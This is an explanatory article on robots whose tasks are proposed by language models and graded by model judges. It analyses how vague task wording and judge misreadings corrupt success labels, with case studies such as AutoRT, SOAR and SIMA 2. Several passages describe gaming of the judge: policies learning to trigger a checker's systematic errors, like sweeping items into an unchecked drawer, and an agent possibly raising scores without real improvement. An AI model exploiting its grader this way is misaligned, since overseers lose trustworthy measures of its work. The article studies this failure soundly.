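# Robot tasks proposed by language models without a defined success condition

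## How a robot sets and grades its own tasks

In robot learning, engineers train a robot's controller on recorded examples instead of programming each movement. The trained controller, called a *policy*, turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into movements of an arm and gripper. People have produced much of the training data by steering robots themselves, but some newer systems need far fewer people. In these systems, a language model suggests tasks, the robot attempts them, and a model marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Those marks can determine which recordings the policy learns from, so the definition of success matters, but a task described in everyday words often doesn't specify one.

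### Why robot data are scarce

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from roughly 300 billion tokens (words and word fragments), and the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the whole stock of good, accessible text was about 300 trillion tokens. There is no comparable public stock of robot recordings. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes a robot's training example as a recording of a task that pairs the camera images and joint positions at a given moment with the movement that came next. *Teach and Grow* (2026), comparing the two fields, points out that evidence of contact, failure and recovery does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator.

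Estimates of the gap between robot data and the data used to train language models are crude but similar in scale. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The largest robot dataset reported by then came to about one year. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compares tokens instead and puts Open X-Embodiment, which pools robot recordings from many laboratories, at about 1/200,000 the size of a large language model's training corpus. Both figures depend on converting between very different kinds of data, so neither is very reliable.

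The obstacle is mostly the cost of teleoperation, in which a person uses controls to move the robot through a task while the system records. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* that every hour of real-robot data requires hardware, an operator and a reset, when somebody puts the objects back for the next try. In their table of such datasets, the longest with a stated duration is 3,591 hours, or about five months of one robot working day and night. The work is also dull, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026), profiled an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of what operators record is useful.

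In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist announced a model whose first stage of training used over half a million hours of physical activity, all recorded by wearable devices on people rather than by robots. The model then needed only about an hour of robot data for each task shown. Half a million hours is 57 years, far more than one year but far less than 100,000. So recordings of people can supply some of the data robots lack, but not all of it.

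### Why builders let a model choose the tasks

Robot data also costs less to collect when the robot practises without an operator. The recordings then include the policy's own failures and recoveries, which scripted motions tend to miss. Ye and colleagues also warn that the current policy's abilities shape all the data it collects, so a weak policy can record many poor attempts.

Early projects of this kind mostly kept to grasping because, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains, a robot can detect whether it is holding something and so can grade each attempt fairly reliably by itself. One such dataset has 580,000 attempts at a single task. To learn more than grasping, a robot needs many different tasks, and somebody has to think of new ones for every kitchen and office it enters.

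Robot builders have used language models to propose tasks. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) considers a fleet with more robots than human supervisors, working in buildings whose layout and contents the system does not know in advance. Nobody could write a task list for each robot in each room. A language model can suggest dozens of tasks, and it has learned enough about ordinary rooms that most of its suggestions are sensible. For example, it should propose opening a drawer only when the drawer is closed.

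### The loop, step by step

Ahn and colleagues' system is one example of the loop on real robots. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) describes another, called SOAR. Some systems leave out a step or merge two.

A vision-language model first describes the scene in the robot's camera image, usually with a list of objects. In *RADAR*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the model name each object and its shape, then restrict tasks to the objects on that list so that the robot isn't given a task involving an object that isn't there.

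The *proposer* is the model that then suggests tasks for the robot. It may be a separate language model or the same one that described the scene. It receives the scene description, typically with a prompt about the robot's role, its physical limits and some rules of conduct, and returns a few tasks in ordinary sentences. Those sentences don't have to state when a task is over unless the builders require it.

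In Ahn and colleagues' design, a language model then filters the proposed tasks using rules about safety and what the robot's body can do. For example, it rejects a task that needs two hands if the robot has one arm. The rules don't require that anyone be able to tell afterwards whether the robot succeeded.

The robot now uses its policy to attempt one of the surviving tasks. An *attempt* is one run from the starting scene to the end.

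When the robot stops, the *judge* decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge can be a person or a *checker*, which is code that returns success or failure. Checkers use *predicates*, true-or-false tests on the scene such as "the cup is inside the sink". These tests are easy to run in a simulator, because the program already holds the position of every object. On a real counter, the only information comes from cameras and the robot's own sensors, and many chores have no easy test. A second survey titled *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of washing a cup, and argues that data collection without people can grow only if grading and resets are both reliable. Builders who want to go beyond grasping therefore often use a vision-language model as the judge. Zhou and colleagues give theirs the text of the task and the last image of the attempt, and ask whether the robot did it.

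The system stores the verdict with the recording as a *label*. The label is a single bit, attached in Zhou and colleagues' case to about a hundred recorded steps of movement. Its most direct use is to select training data, with the system retraining the policy only on the attempts labelled as successes. A robot that runs on program code can instead save the code from a successful attempt as a skill for later.

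Labels can also steer the choice of the next task. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), where robots practise in simulation, the system scores each candidate task by multiplying two numbers. The first measures novelty. For each pairing of an object and a skill in the task, the system calculates 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times it has tried that pairing, and then averages the results. An untried pairing scores 1, and one tried three times scores 0.5. The second number is 4r(1 − r), where r is a cautious estimate of the past success rate of the skills the task requires. It peaks at 1 when r is one half, drops to 0.36 at a success rate of 90%, and is zero for skills that always or never work. This favours tasks whose skills have succeeded about half the time, according to the robot's labels. Zhou and colleagues use a simpler rule that doesn't need the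 labels, picking the feasible task with the fewest attempts so far.

The scene has to be reset before the next round, and people often do this. Wang and colleagues automate it by having the model write an undo plan together with the original plan. The undo plan starts by reversing the last step. For example, if a robot has pushed a yellow block into place and then stacked a red one, it takes the red block off before moving the yellow one back.

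### "Tidy the counter"

Suppose the proposer returns the task "tidy the counter". *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists a similar command, "clean this up", among those that leave out what to handle, where, how and when. The counter holds two mugs, a box of cereal and some letters. The mugs and the cereal are usually kept in a cupboard. The letters lie in a loose heap at the far end of the counter, which is their usual place.

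A *reading* is one precise interpretation of a task's wording, exact enough to settle for every attempt whether it succeeded. Here are three that a reasonable person might hold:

- **Clear:** no loose objects remain on the counter.
- **Neat:** whatever remains on the counter stands in neat order.
- **Home:** each thing is in its usual place.

Now let four attempts end in four different scenes.

| Final scene | Clear | Neat | Home |
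|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs, cereal and a squared-up pile of letters stand in a straight row on the counter | failure | success | failure |
| Everything is in one drawer and the counter is bare | success | success | failure |
| Mugs and cereal are in the cupboard; the letters lie in their loose heap at the far end | failure | failure | success |
| Mugs and cereal are in the cupboard; the letters form a square stack at the far end | failure | success | success |

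No scene gets the same verdict under all three readings. The robot and final images are the same each time, but one of the four attempts passes under Clear, two pass under Home and three pass under Neat.

The drawer passes under Neat because nothing remains on the counter, and a claim about whatever remains is trivially true when nothing does. Many people would object to that result. They have a fourth reading in mind, perhaps one in which the inside of the drawer counts too, which the three-word task doesn't rule out.

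If the letters' usual place is on the counter, no final scene can satisfy both Clear and Home, so even a cautious robot cannot satisfy every reading by doing the job more thoroughly. The readings do agree on some scenes. For example, all three return failure if the robot never moves and the mugs stay where they were.

The readings also require different evidence. One good picture of the counter is enough to check Clear. Checking Home requires a look inside the cupboard and knowledge of this household that no picture of the final scene contains. Generalist says more broadly of its own robots that the definition of success is "not universal" and is ultimately up to the user.

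### Two faults with the same label

Suppose the proposer's reading is Clear, and the robot puts everything into the drawer except one white mug, which it leaves standing against white tiles. Under Clear, the attempt is a failure. A judge will return success if it fails to detect the mug, or if it detects the mug but applies Neat, since one upright mug doesn't make a mess. Both cases leave the same stored record, with the same images, instruction and incorrect success bit.

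In the first case, the judge misperceives the scene. Wang and colleagues trace false success labels in an earlier system partly to visual hallucination, in which a model reports something that the image does not show. Their own judge works in three stages and leaves the final verdict to fixed logic. A second camera or a stronger model might also help. These measures do little for the second case, where the judge sees the scene correctly but interprets the task differently. Better perception would only make that judge more consistent, so anyone who checked it by asking for the same verdict twice would be falsely reassured.

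The label alone doesn't show whether the judge failed to detect the mug or interpreted the instruction as allowing it to stay. One test is to have the judge list the objects on the counter before it gives a verdict. If the list includes the mug and the verdict is still success, perception was probably not the problem. Another is to show the judge the same images with the instruction reworded as "no loose objects remain on the counter". If the verdict changes to failure, that suggests the problem was how the judge interpreted the original instruction. If it doesn't change, that suggests a perception error. Neither test is conclusive, because the list may have little to do with how the model reached its verdict, and the new wording might simply prompt a closer search of the counter.

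The second case is a fault only if the proposer had an interpretation of the task and that interpretation is the one that counts. If the builders asked only for a task, the proposer supplied just three words, and nothing on record shows that Clear is the correct interpretation rather than Neat.

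## What an undefined success condition does to the labels

A task can leave success undefined because its wording fits several objects, has vague limits, describes a movement without an endpoint, or depends on someone's taste. Adding detail fixes some of these problems, but in other cases it only moves the ambiguity elsewhere. The harm from the remaining ambiguity depends on how often the proposer's and judge's interpretations lead to different verdicts on the robot's actual attempts.

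### Four kinds of unclear wording

An *ambiguous* instruction has two or more distinct interpretations. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Pick up the apple on the table" when the table holds several apples. "Put the cup in the sink" is ambiguous in the same way if there are two cups. The proposer can remove the ambiguity completely by adding detail, such as "the blue cup".

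An unspecific task isn't always ambiguous. Ahn and colleagues list real proposals from their system, including "Pick up a toy from the floor". Any toy will do, so the judge doesn't need to know which one was meant. The task would be ambiguous if it were "Pick up the toy from the floor" and there were two toys there.

*Vague* words have borderline cases. The same system proposed that the robot "arrange the cord and cable on the table neatly". A tight coil is neat and a tangle isn't, but a loose loop with one end sticking out is a borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* separates borderline cases that a better test could settle from those that no inquiry could settle. The loop is the second kind, because a sharper camera can show how far the end sticks out but not whether that is too far to be neat.

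Adding detail to a vague task often just moves the borderline. "Neatly coiled", for example, leaves open how round the coil must be. A numerical threshold settles whether each attempt passes, but it is a new rule, since a speaker can't give an ordinary vague word a sharp cut-off just by intending one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. People can then disagree about whether the rule suits the word. *SPECOLA* (2026), which presents a tool for evaluating robots, describes a benchmark task of putting two mugs on two plates. The benchmark requires each mug's centre to be less than 30 mm horizontally from its plate's centre, and it failed several attempts in which both mugs were resting on their plates.

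Other tasks have no defined end state. Ahn and colleagues' system proposed "Adjust the position of the plant on the table", without specifying where the plant should end up. Linguists similarly distinguish activities, such as running, from accomplishments, such as crossing the street, which include a result. *Tense and Aspect* (2014), another entry in the Stanford encyclopedia, explains that somebody who was pushing a cart has pushed a cart, whereas somebody who was building a house may never have built one. "Adjust the plant" is closer to pushing a cart, because moving it one centimetre might count. Adding detail mostly fixes this problem. "Move the plant to the left half of the table" is unclear only if the pot straddles the middle.

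Even a clear end state may not show whether the robot did the task. Another of the system's proposals was "Pick up the glass from the table and put it back down". A judge that is given only the final image, like the one in SOAR, can't tell whether the robot completed this task or never moved. The survey *Physical AI* says evaluators should also specify time limits and how they treat retries and human assistance, since a 90% success rate with retries is not the same as 90% on the first attempt.

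*Evaluative* wording depends on somebody's standards. Ahn and colleagues' system suggested rearranging plants "for better aesthetic appeal", and *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) gives the similar example of "the nice book". Two people could agree on the position of every plant and still disagree about which arrangement looks better. The proposer can specify whose taste counts, which makes the task gradable if that person is available to ask. It can also replace appeal with even spacing, which a program can measure, but that changes the task. The word "better" can also describe something measurable. The system suggested moving a plant "for better sunlight exposure", which a light meter could check.

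These faults can combine. Sun and colleagues note that in a room with several tables, "Move closer to the table" is ambiguous about which table and vague about how close.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that language models inferred unstated requirements 41.1% of the time, but that underspecified prompts were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording. Stating every requirement didn't consistently improve results, partly because requirements can conflict. So longer task descriptions don't reliably fix even the faults that more detail could remove in principle.

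### How often the label contradicts the proposer's intent

Suppose the proposer does have a definite reading. Let P(x) be the verdict of that reading on an attempt x, and let J(x) be the verdict of the judge's reading. Each is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The *mismatch* d is the probability that the two verdicts differ, over the attempts that the current policy produces:

d = Pr[P(x) ≠ J(x)]

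The judge can also misperceive the scene and therefore record the opposite of what its own reading requires. Let e be the probability that this happens. For simplicity, assume that e is the same for successes and failures and doesn't depend on whether the readings differ.

The label contradicts the proposer's intent when exactly one thing goes wrong. Either the readings differ and the judge perceives the scene correctly, or the readings agree and the judge misperceives it:

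Pr[label contradicts intent] = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e

This calculation and the later ones about readings are derived here using only basic probability, and are not published results about robots. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the same identity for a different question, how often a classifier disagrees with randomly flipped labels.

If d = 0.3 and e = 0.1, the readings differ on 30 of 100 attempts. The judge perceives 27 of those 30 correctly and so labels them wrongly. It misperceives the other 3, which gives them the right label by accident. It also misperceives 7 of the 70 attempts on which the readings agree, so 34 labels in total contradict the proposer's intent, a rate of 0.34. Perfect perception would reduce the rate only to 0.30, while identical readings would reduce it to 0.10 even with the same perception error.

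The assumption that the two faults are independent is probably wrong, because an attempt that leaves the scene half tidy may be hard both to see and to classify. The rate would drop to 0.20 if every perception error fell on an attempt where the readings differ, since more of the faults would cancel, and it would rise to 0.40 if every error fell where the readings agree.

The direction of the mismatch matters too. Suppose perception is perfect and 20 of 100 attempts satisfy the proposer's reading. A lenient judge passes those 20 and another 30, so d is 0.3. If the system trains only on labelled successes, 60% of its training examples are failures by the proposer's standard. Now suppose 50 attempts satisfy the proposer's reading and a strict judge passes only 20 of them. Again d is 0.3, but every training example is a real success, and the system only misses out on 30 good attempts. Robot labels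 therefore need separate rates for false positives and false negatives, which *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses in its study of noisy rewards in language model training.

### Fixed and changing misreadings

A judge that applies the same unintended reading to every attempt gives consistent labels for a different task. If its reading changes from one attempt to the next, the labels are inconsistent and look more like noise.

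Learning can still work when labels contain a lot of purely random noise. Diochnos presents a 1988 result by Angluin and Laird for the case where every label has the same chance η of being flipped. If η is below one half, the expected ranking of candidate classifiers stays the same, but the learner needs more data. The number of examples the theorem requires grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 6.25 at η = 0.3.

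More data doesn't correct a fixed misreading. Suppose the intended result is a bare counter, but the judge always checks whether each thing is in its usual place. Its labels are identical to those a perfect judge would give if the intended result were everything in its usual place, so no number of labels can show which task was intended. The misreading has the same effect as the adversary in a standard method, described by Diochnos, for proving that learning is impossible. The adversary arranges the noise so that two competing answers produce the same data, and then no learner can tell which is right.

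Testing on held-out data doesn't expose the problem either. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warns that if one mechanism labelled all the data, the test set contains the same systematic errors as the training set. High accuracy may then show only that the learner has fitted those errors well.

Training can also make a fixed misreading more frequent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), on the automatic checkers used to train language models, calls an error systematic if it depends on a property of the response, such as a keyword. A model in training can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. The robot equivalent might be a judge that ignores the inside of drawers. At first the policy rarely sweeps everything into a drawer, so d is small. Whenever it does, the judge returns success, and retraining on the successes makes the sweep more common. A value of d measured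 before training may therefore be too low afterwards.

If the judge's reading of the task changes between attempts, the label errors are less persistent, but they aren't the uniform noise in Angluin and Laird's result. The wrong labels all fall on attempts where the readings differ, which can reverse a comparison between two policies. Suppose the proposer's intended outcome is a bare counter. The judge checks for a bare counter in a random 55% of attempts, and in the other 45% it checks whether each thing is in its usual place. Policy A clears the counter in 60% of its attempts by sweeping everything into a drawer, so it never puts everything in its usual place. Policy B puts everything in its usual place in 90% of its attempts, which leaves the letters on the counter. All other attempts fail under both readings, and the judge perceives every scene correctly.

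| Policy | Success under the proposer's reading | Success according to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.55 × 60% = 33% |
| B | 0% | 0.45 × 90% = 40.5% |

Policy B looks better even though it never does what the proposer wanted and the judge uses the proposer's reading most of the time. If the judge graded each attempt many times and its reading varied independently each time, the majority verdict would eventually match the proposer's reading and put A ahead.

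Real judges may have both problems. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 language models as judges of text and found that their ratings of the same response varied between runs, though scores can vary even when the judge's interpretation doesn't. People are also inconsistent about borderline cases. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they disagree with one another about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and sometimes contradict their own earlier answers. Yang and colleagues' result suggests that a judge's interpretation could also stay stable for months and then shift when the builders update the model. The dataset would then contain two blocks of labels, each internally consistent, for nominally the same task.

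### Does a consistent judge simply define the task?

Perhaps the judge's reading of the task should count as the success condition, even if it looks like a misreading. The proposer wrote only three words, which had to be made precise, and the judge did so in the same way every time. On this view, the labels are correct by definition.

The objection is right if the proposer had no particular reading in mind, because d is then undefined. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes similar rating tasks, in which ambiguous criteria allow more than one correct rating for an item. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that sharpened definitions should be judged by simplicity, usefulness and how much ordinary usage they preserve, because borderline cases have no true answer for a definition to match.

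But the system stores the original words with the recording, and the policy learns to connect "tidy the counter" with whatever the judge rewarded. A person who later gives the robot the same instruction has their own reading, U. For that person, the relevant number is the probability that J and U differ, which the judge's consistency doesn't reduce.

The objection would succeed if the builders replaced the stored instruction with the judge's actual rule, such as "no loose objects remain on the counter", because the label would then match the instruction. But someone would have to know that rule, and the outputs of a vision-language model that has only returned "success" or "failure" don't include it. Many rules fit its past verdicts but would give different verdicts on future attempts.

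### When vagueness does no harm

Nearly all everyday instructions are vague, but this usually causes no trouble. A cup balanced on the rim, for example, is a borderline case of "in the sink." If the robot always either drops the cup into the basin or leaves it on the counter, nobody has to decide whether a cup on the rim counts.

The general condition is that all plausible readings agree on the attempts that occur. Let D be the probability that at least two plausible readings disagree about an attempt. If the proposer's and judge's readings are both plausible, d can't be larger than D. If plausible readings disagree on 20 attempts in 1,000, d is at most 0.02, whichever of those readings the proposer had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a related theory called supervaluationism, under which a vague statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making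 it precise.

Whether the readings disagree about an attempt depends on the policy as well as the wording of the task. A robot that barely moves fails under every reading, while one that half-coils a cord produces borderline cases. If the readings differ only in how strict they are, a very good robot avoids disputes by satisfying the strictest. That doesn't work when the readings conflict, as they do on the counter where the letters belong. A more skilled robot can then produce more disputed attempts, because it is able to do something that one reading accepts and another rejects.

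Builders can look for this problem in recorded attempts. *SPECOLA* calculates a score called robustness, which shows how a success rate would change under a different threshold. If the rate barely changes, the exact threshold hardly matters. This check covers only the readings of the task that someone has thought to write down, and it can be unclear which readings are plausible.

A fixed rule for doubtful cases can also limit the damage to the labels. In *F4R* (2026), a study of robots that learn from their failures, a human evaluator counts an outcome as a failure unless the robot has clearly met the success condition. The evaluator still has to decide what counts as clear, but if they apply the rule well, the labelled successes satisfy every plausible reading of the task. Some attempts that the proposer would have accepted are wrongly labelled as failures, though this is usually less harmful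 than a false success when the system trains only on successes.

### When the proposer and the judge are the same model

Using one model as both proposer and judge may well reduce d, but it might not remove the mismatch. The model proposes the task from the starting scene and judges it from the final one, so it could still interpret the task differently the second time.

The shared reading can be bad even if d falls to zero. When P and J are identical, the labels differ from the user's reading exactly as often as the proposer's reading does, which could be very often. Suppose the model takes "tidy" to mean neatly arranged, but the user wants a bare counter. If a robot lines up the mugs, the proposer and the judge will always count that as success, though the user never would. A model is likely to agree with itself whether its reading is good or bad, so its agreement is hardly evidence either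 way.

Using a different model as judge would give better evidence if its mistakes were independent of the proposer's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two language models tend to make the same errors, especially if they share a developer or base architecture, or if both are accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models as judges on preference datasets, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. In up to 28% of its comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another when the test treated the judges' votes as independent, but not when it allowed for correlation.

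Neither result shows that the models shared an interpretation, since they could also have made the same factual mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) addresses the question more directly. Its automated judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The paper suggests that every judge may have read the criteria too literally or missed unwritten conventions, but it also lists shared training and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, and its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

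## What robots that set their own tasks have been asked to do

AutoRT produced most of the loosely worded proposals quoted so far, but in about 95% of its recorded attempts the robot was only trying to pick up one named object. Later systems in which a model grades a real robot's attempts have mostly used short task lists written by researchers. Experiments on real robots have therefore rarely combined vague tasks with automatic grading, and the published results give only indirect evidence about the combination.

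### AutoRT's three prompts

Google DeepMind ran AutoRT on 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months, with one person supervising three to five mobile robots at a time. Ahn and colleagues controlled the robots in three ways: a person operated the robot, a learned policy called RT-2 followed a written instruction, or a scripted program tried to pick something up. The language model that proposed tasks had a different prompt for each.

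The prompt for human operators asked for ten tasks with "complex, creative, precise and dexterous motions" and ruled out "boring pick and place". It gave inserting a key into a lock as an example of a good task. RT-2's prompt also asked for ten tasks, but it listed seven forms to choose from, such as "knock down x", "place x upright" and "move x near y". For the scripted program, every proposal had to be the word "pick" followed by the name of an object.

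The builders matched the tasks to what each controller could do. There is no sign that they considered grading, but the narrower prompts made it easier. "Pick banana" is done when the robot is holding the banana, and most of the tasks on RT-2's list are nearly as clear. "Move x near y" is an exception because it sets no distance.

The open prompt produced much harder cases. Ahn and colleagues published videos of people using the robots to arrange cups into a circle, fluff the pillows on a couch and count the objects on a table. It's unclear how round the circle must be or when a pillow is fluffed enough, and the final image can't show whether the objects were counted.

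Users could also give the proposer a theme. When the theme was "How would you clean this mess?", it suggested organising the electronics on a desk "to create a cleaner work space" and wrapping a wire "neatly to prevent tangling". Six of the ten proposals printed in the paper with a theme include a purpose or standard like these, compared with one of the ten printed without a theme. Ahn and colleagues selected the examples, so the proportions are only suggestive. Still, the difference makes sense, because somebody who asks for cleaning or gardening wants the room improved, and the model includes that improvement in the task.

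The success rates differed greatly between the three controllers:

| Controller | Attempts | Success rate | Successes, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | 73,293 | 21% | 15,400 |
| Human operator | 3,060 | 82% | 2,500 |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% | 44 |

The most loosely worded tasks had the highest success rate, but a person was steering the robot. That person could refuse a bad proposal before starting and decide what the task meant along the way, so the success rate doesn't show that loose wording is harmless. RT-2 did badly on much plainer tasks. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to rooms and objects that differed a lot from its training data, and they ran it less often as a result.

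People probably judged which attempts succeeded, but the paper doesn't say so or give the standards they used. According to *Physical AI*, AutoRT relied on human supervision to judge success, whereas an earlier system, RoboCat, used models trained on crowd-sourced annotations. Zhou and colleagues also note that AutoRT had no automatic success detection. The 21% couldn't have come from the scripted program's records, because its published pseudocode sets "picked" to true once the gripper has closed near the object, even if it has grasped nothing.

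### Feasible tasks and gradable tasks

Ahn and colleagues tested whether the proposed tasks were feasible, meaning that the robot could do them. They put the robot in front of five scenes and collected 75 tasks from each of three methods. The simplest method joined a random verb to an object in view, which produced nonsense such as "open keyboard", and 39 of its tasks were feasible. The language model proposed 62 feasible tasks without a theme and 58 with one, a difference too small to mean much. The theme more than doubled the number of relevant tasks, from 21 to 46.

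A feasible task, such as rearranging plants for better appearance, can still be impossible to grade. AutoRT's filter checked whether tasks were safe and feasible, but not whether they could be graded. One worked example in its prompt rejects picking up a shadow because a shadow isn't a real object, and another accepts "count the pieces of candy in the drawer" as a task for a human operator. In a sample of 259 proposals from 64 scenes, Ahn and colleagues found 31 that were unsafe or infeasible, of which the filter rejected 17. The other 14 all came from the open prompt for human operators, which Ahn and colleagues attributed to that prompt's demand for variety. The operators rejected those 14 themselves, a check that a system without operators would lack. The researchers didn't count how many of the 259 tasks had a clear end state.

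The AutoRT paper measures its results mainly by how varied the data were. One score is the average distance between instructions, after each has been converted into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The better version of AutoRT scored 1.137, compared with 1.073 for the instructions in RT-1, an earlier Google dataset. An instruction can raise this score even if nobody could grade the result. A second score measures how much the recordings differed visually from earlier ones. In a small trial, the robot read this score aloud after each attempt and supervisors rearranged the scene to raise it, which led to crooked tables and overturned recycling bins.

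Ahn and colleagues also retrained the RT-1 policy on an equal mixture of its original data and AutoRT's, as what they call a sanity check. Before retraining, the policy failed all 24 attempts to pick up objects at different heights; afterward, it succeeded in 3. On wiping tasks, it improved from 1 success in 10 to 3 in 10. These numbers are too small to show much about the value of the data, let alone the accuracy of the labels.

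### Fixed lists and automatic judges

Zhou and colleagues limited their system, SOAR, to tasks they had listed in advance, because they found that their vision-language model, CogVLM, couldn't yet account for what the robot could physically do. For example, it might suggest opening a microwave that was out of reach. Each of ten scenes had a list of two to six tasks, such as "put the mushroom in the blue bowl" and "open the drawer". CogVLM, which they never retrained, identified the feasible tasks on the list and later graded the attempts.

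Proposing tasks and judging success both relied on yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 turned a task such as "put the green block into the brown bowl" into the question "Is the green block in the brown bowl?". A "no" before an attempt meant that the task was available, and a "yes" afterwards meant that the robot had succeeded. The same question could often serve both purposes, which left little room for the proposer and the judge to interpret the task differently. If SOAR were given "tidy the counter", GPT-4 would have to choose one interpretation when it wrote the question, and anyone could read the question to see which one it had chosen.

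The judge mislabeled some attempts even though the questions it was asked were clear. Zhou and colleagues graded 546 attempts by hand and found that the judge was right about 78.87% of them. It passed every real success, but only 63% of the attempts it passed were real successes. These figures imply that it passed about 312 attempts, about 115 of them wrongly. Because the tasks were so plain, the judge probably made most of these errors by misreading the scene, not the instruction. The sample may not be typical, because the judge passed 57% of it but only 33% of the 30,582 attempts in the full dataset.

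The robots' average success across the ten scenes still rose from 28% to 57% after about 120 robot-hours of practice. One likely reason is that training relied less on the language label than it would in a simpler design. SOAR splits the policy into two models. An image-editing model takes the instruction and the current camera image and draws the scene as it should look a little later. A second model then moves the robot towards that picture. Only the second model learns from the new recordings, and its training goals are frames that the robot actually reached later in the same attempt. Even if the judge mistakenly passes an attempt to open a drawer that stayed shut, the recording accurately shows how the robot got to where it ended up.

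Zhou and colleagues write that this training doesn't use the success labels, but also that they retrained only on attempts the judge had passed, so the labels did affect which recordings the policy saw. They compared SOAR with a policy that learns directly from the instruction, on six tasks. The direct policy went from 0% to 32% with recordings from the same scene, then fell to 28% with recordings from all ten scenes. SOAR went from 33% to 58% and then to 65%. These results are consistent with wrong labels hurting the direct policy more, but that policy also had trouble with unfamiliar objects from the start, so the labels may not be the main cause.

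SOAR's design would also leave a vague task ambiguous. If the task were to tidy a counter, the image-editing model would have to draw one particular tidy counter, and its pictures can differ each time even for the same instruction and scene. The robot could then pursue one interpretation of the task while the judge applied another.

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FIND, a newer system with far better judges. It chooses from a library of eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, or hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. Finishing one task sets up its partner, so people seldom need to reset the scene. Fang and colleagues fixed the library partly to keep the tasks within the policy's abilities, and they leave open-ended task discovery to future work.

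FIND's judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, receives one image from before the attempt and one from after. The two images show whether the robot opened a drawer or the drawer was already open, but they can't show whether the robot picked up a glass and put it back down.

Fang and colleagues compared five models' judgments with human labels on 100 such pairs. Accuracy ranged from 95% to 100%. Terra got every pair right, but a perfect score on 100 pairs is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. All five models did slightly worse at identifying feasible tasks, at 88% to 96%. SOAR's judge was much less accurate, but it was an older model given one image and different tasks, so the comparison isn't evidence about the effect of wording.

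People, rather than FIND's own judge, assessed the policy before and after practice in five separate runs, and average success rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, people rearranged the scene 30 times but supplied no labels.

Other recent real-robot systems also limit the choice of tasks, which somewhat reduces variety. *Tether* (2026) describes a robot that practised six tasks for about 26 hours and recorded 1,085 successes in 1,946 attempts. Wang and colleagues give the proposer somewhat more freedom. Their model writes its own tasks but has to match each step to one of a few human demonstrations. The match can be loose. For example, the model can use a demonstration of closing a box to fold a towel.

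### Open proposals in 2025 and 2026

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the proposals open by doing without labels. A vision-language model writes instructions for a real robot, such as "push the object forward", with no fixed list to choose from. The model is prompted to vary the verbs and object descriptions, because small changes in wording make the policy behave differently, which adds variety to the recordings. The robot can run for up to eight hours without supervision.

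"Push the object forward" has no endpoint, but that doesn't matter here because nobody grades the attempts. The recordings train a *world model*, which predicts the camera images that will follow a given movement, and a failed grasp is as informative for this purpose as a successful one. Yin and colleagues compared a model trained on six hours of robot play with one trained on six hours of human demonstrations. The model trained on play predicted missed grasps more accurately, with an error of 0.066 against 0.080. Success doesn't have to be defined until somebody uses the world model to evaluate a policy or improve it at a particular task. Defining it for a few chosen tasks may be easier than defining it for every instruction the proposer writes.

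The clearest case of open proposals with automatic grading comes from video games. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes training an agent that plays by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. To let the agent improve by itself, the team used Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to propose tasks and judge the agent's attempts. The team prompted Gemini to suggest instructions that the agent could probably carry out from its current position. Gemini could also use earlier results to concentrate on the agent's weak skills.

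The judge watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100 using a written rubric. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. So an agent that gathers the berries after a long detour might score below 50, though most people would probably agree that it had gathered them.

It's also unclear why the threshold should be 50. The SIMA Team adjusted the rubric on a small set of attempts until its scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts. These preferences show which of two attempts is better, but not whether either is good enough. If every score were ten points lower, the judge would rank the attempts in the same order but pass fewer of them.

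The team first had the agent practice a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. Some tasks were clear, such as "Open the workshop hut menu", but others were less so, such as "Go closer to the rain collector", which a single step might satisfy. The agent initially scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks, but eventually did so on all of them. Its average score also overtook that of experienced human players. The judge that produced all these scores also guided the training, so the agent may have learned to get higher scores without getting better at the tasks.

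A second test is more convincing. The proposer chose tasks freely during practice, and people then instructed the trained agent to advance through the game. The trained agent got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. The game itself determines whether a player has built a shelter, so the improvement must be at least partly real. The test doesn't show how many of the labels were right, because an agent can learn from a mixture of right and wrong ones.

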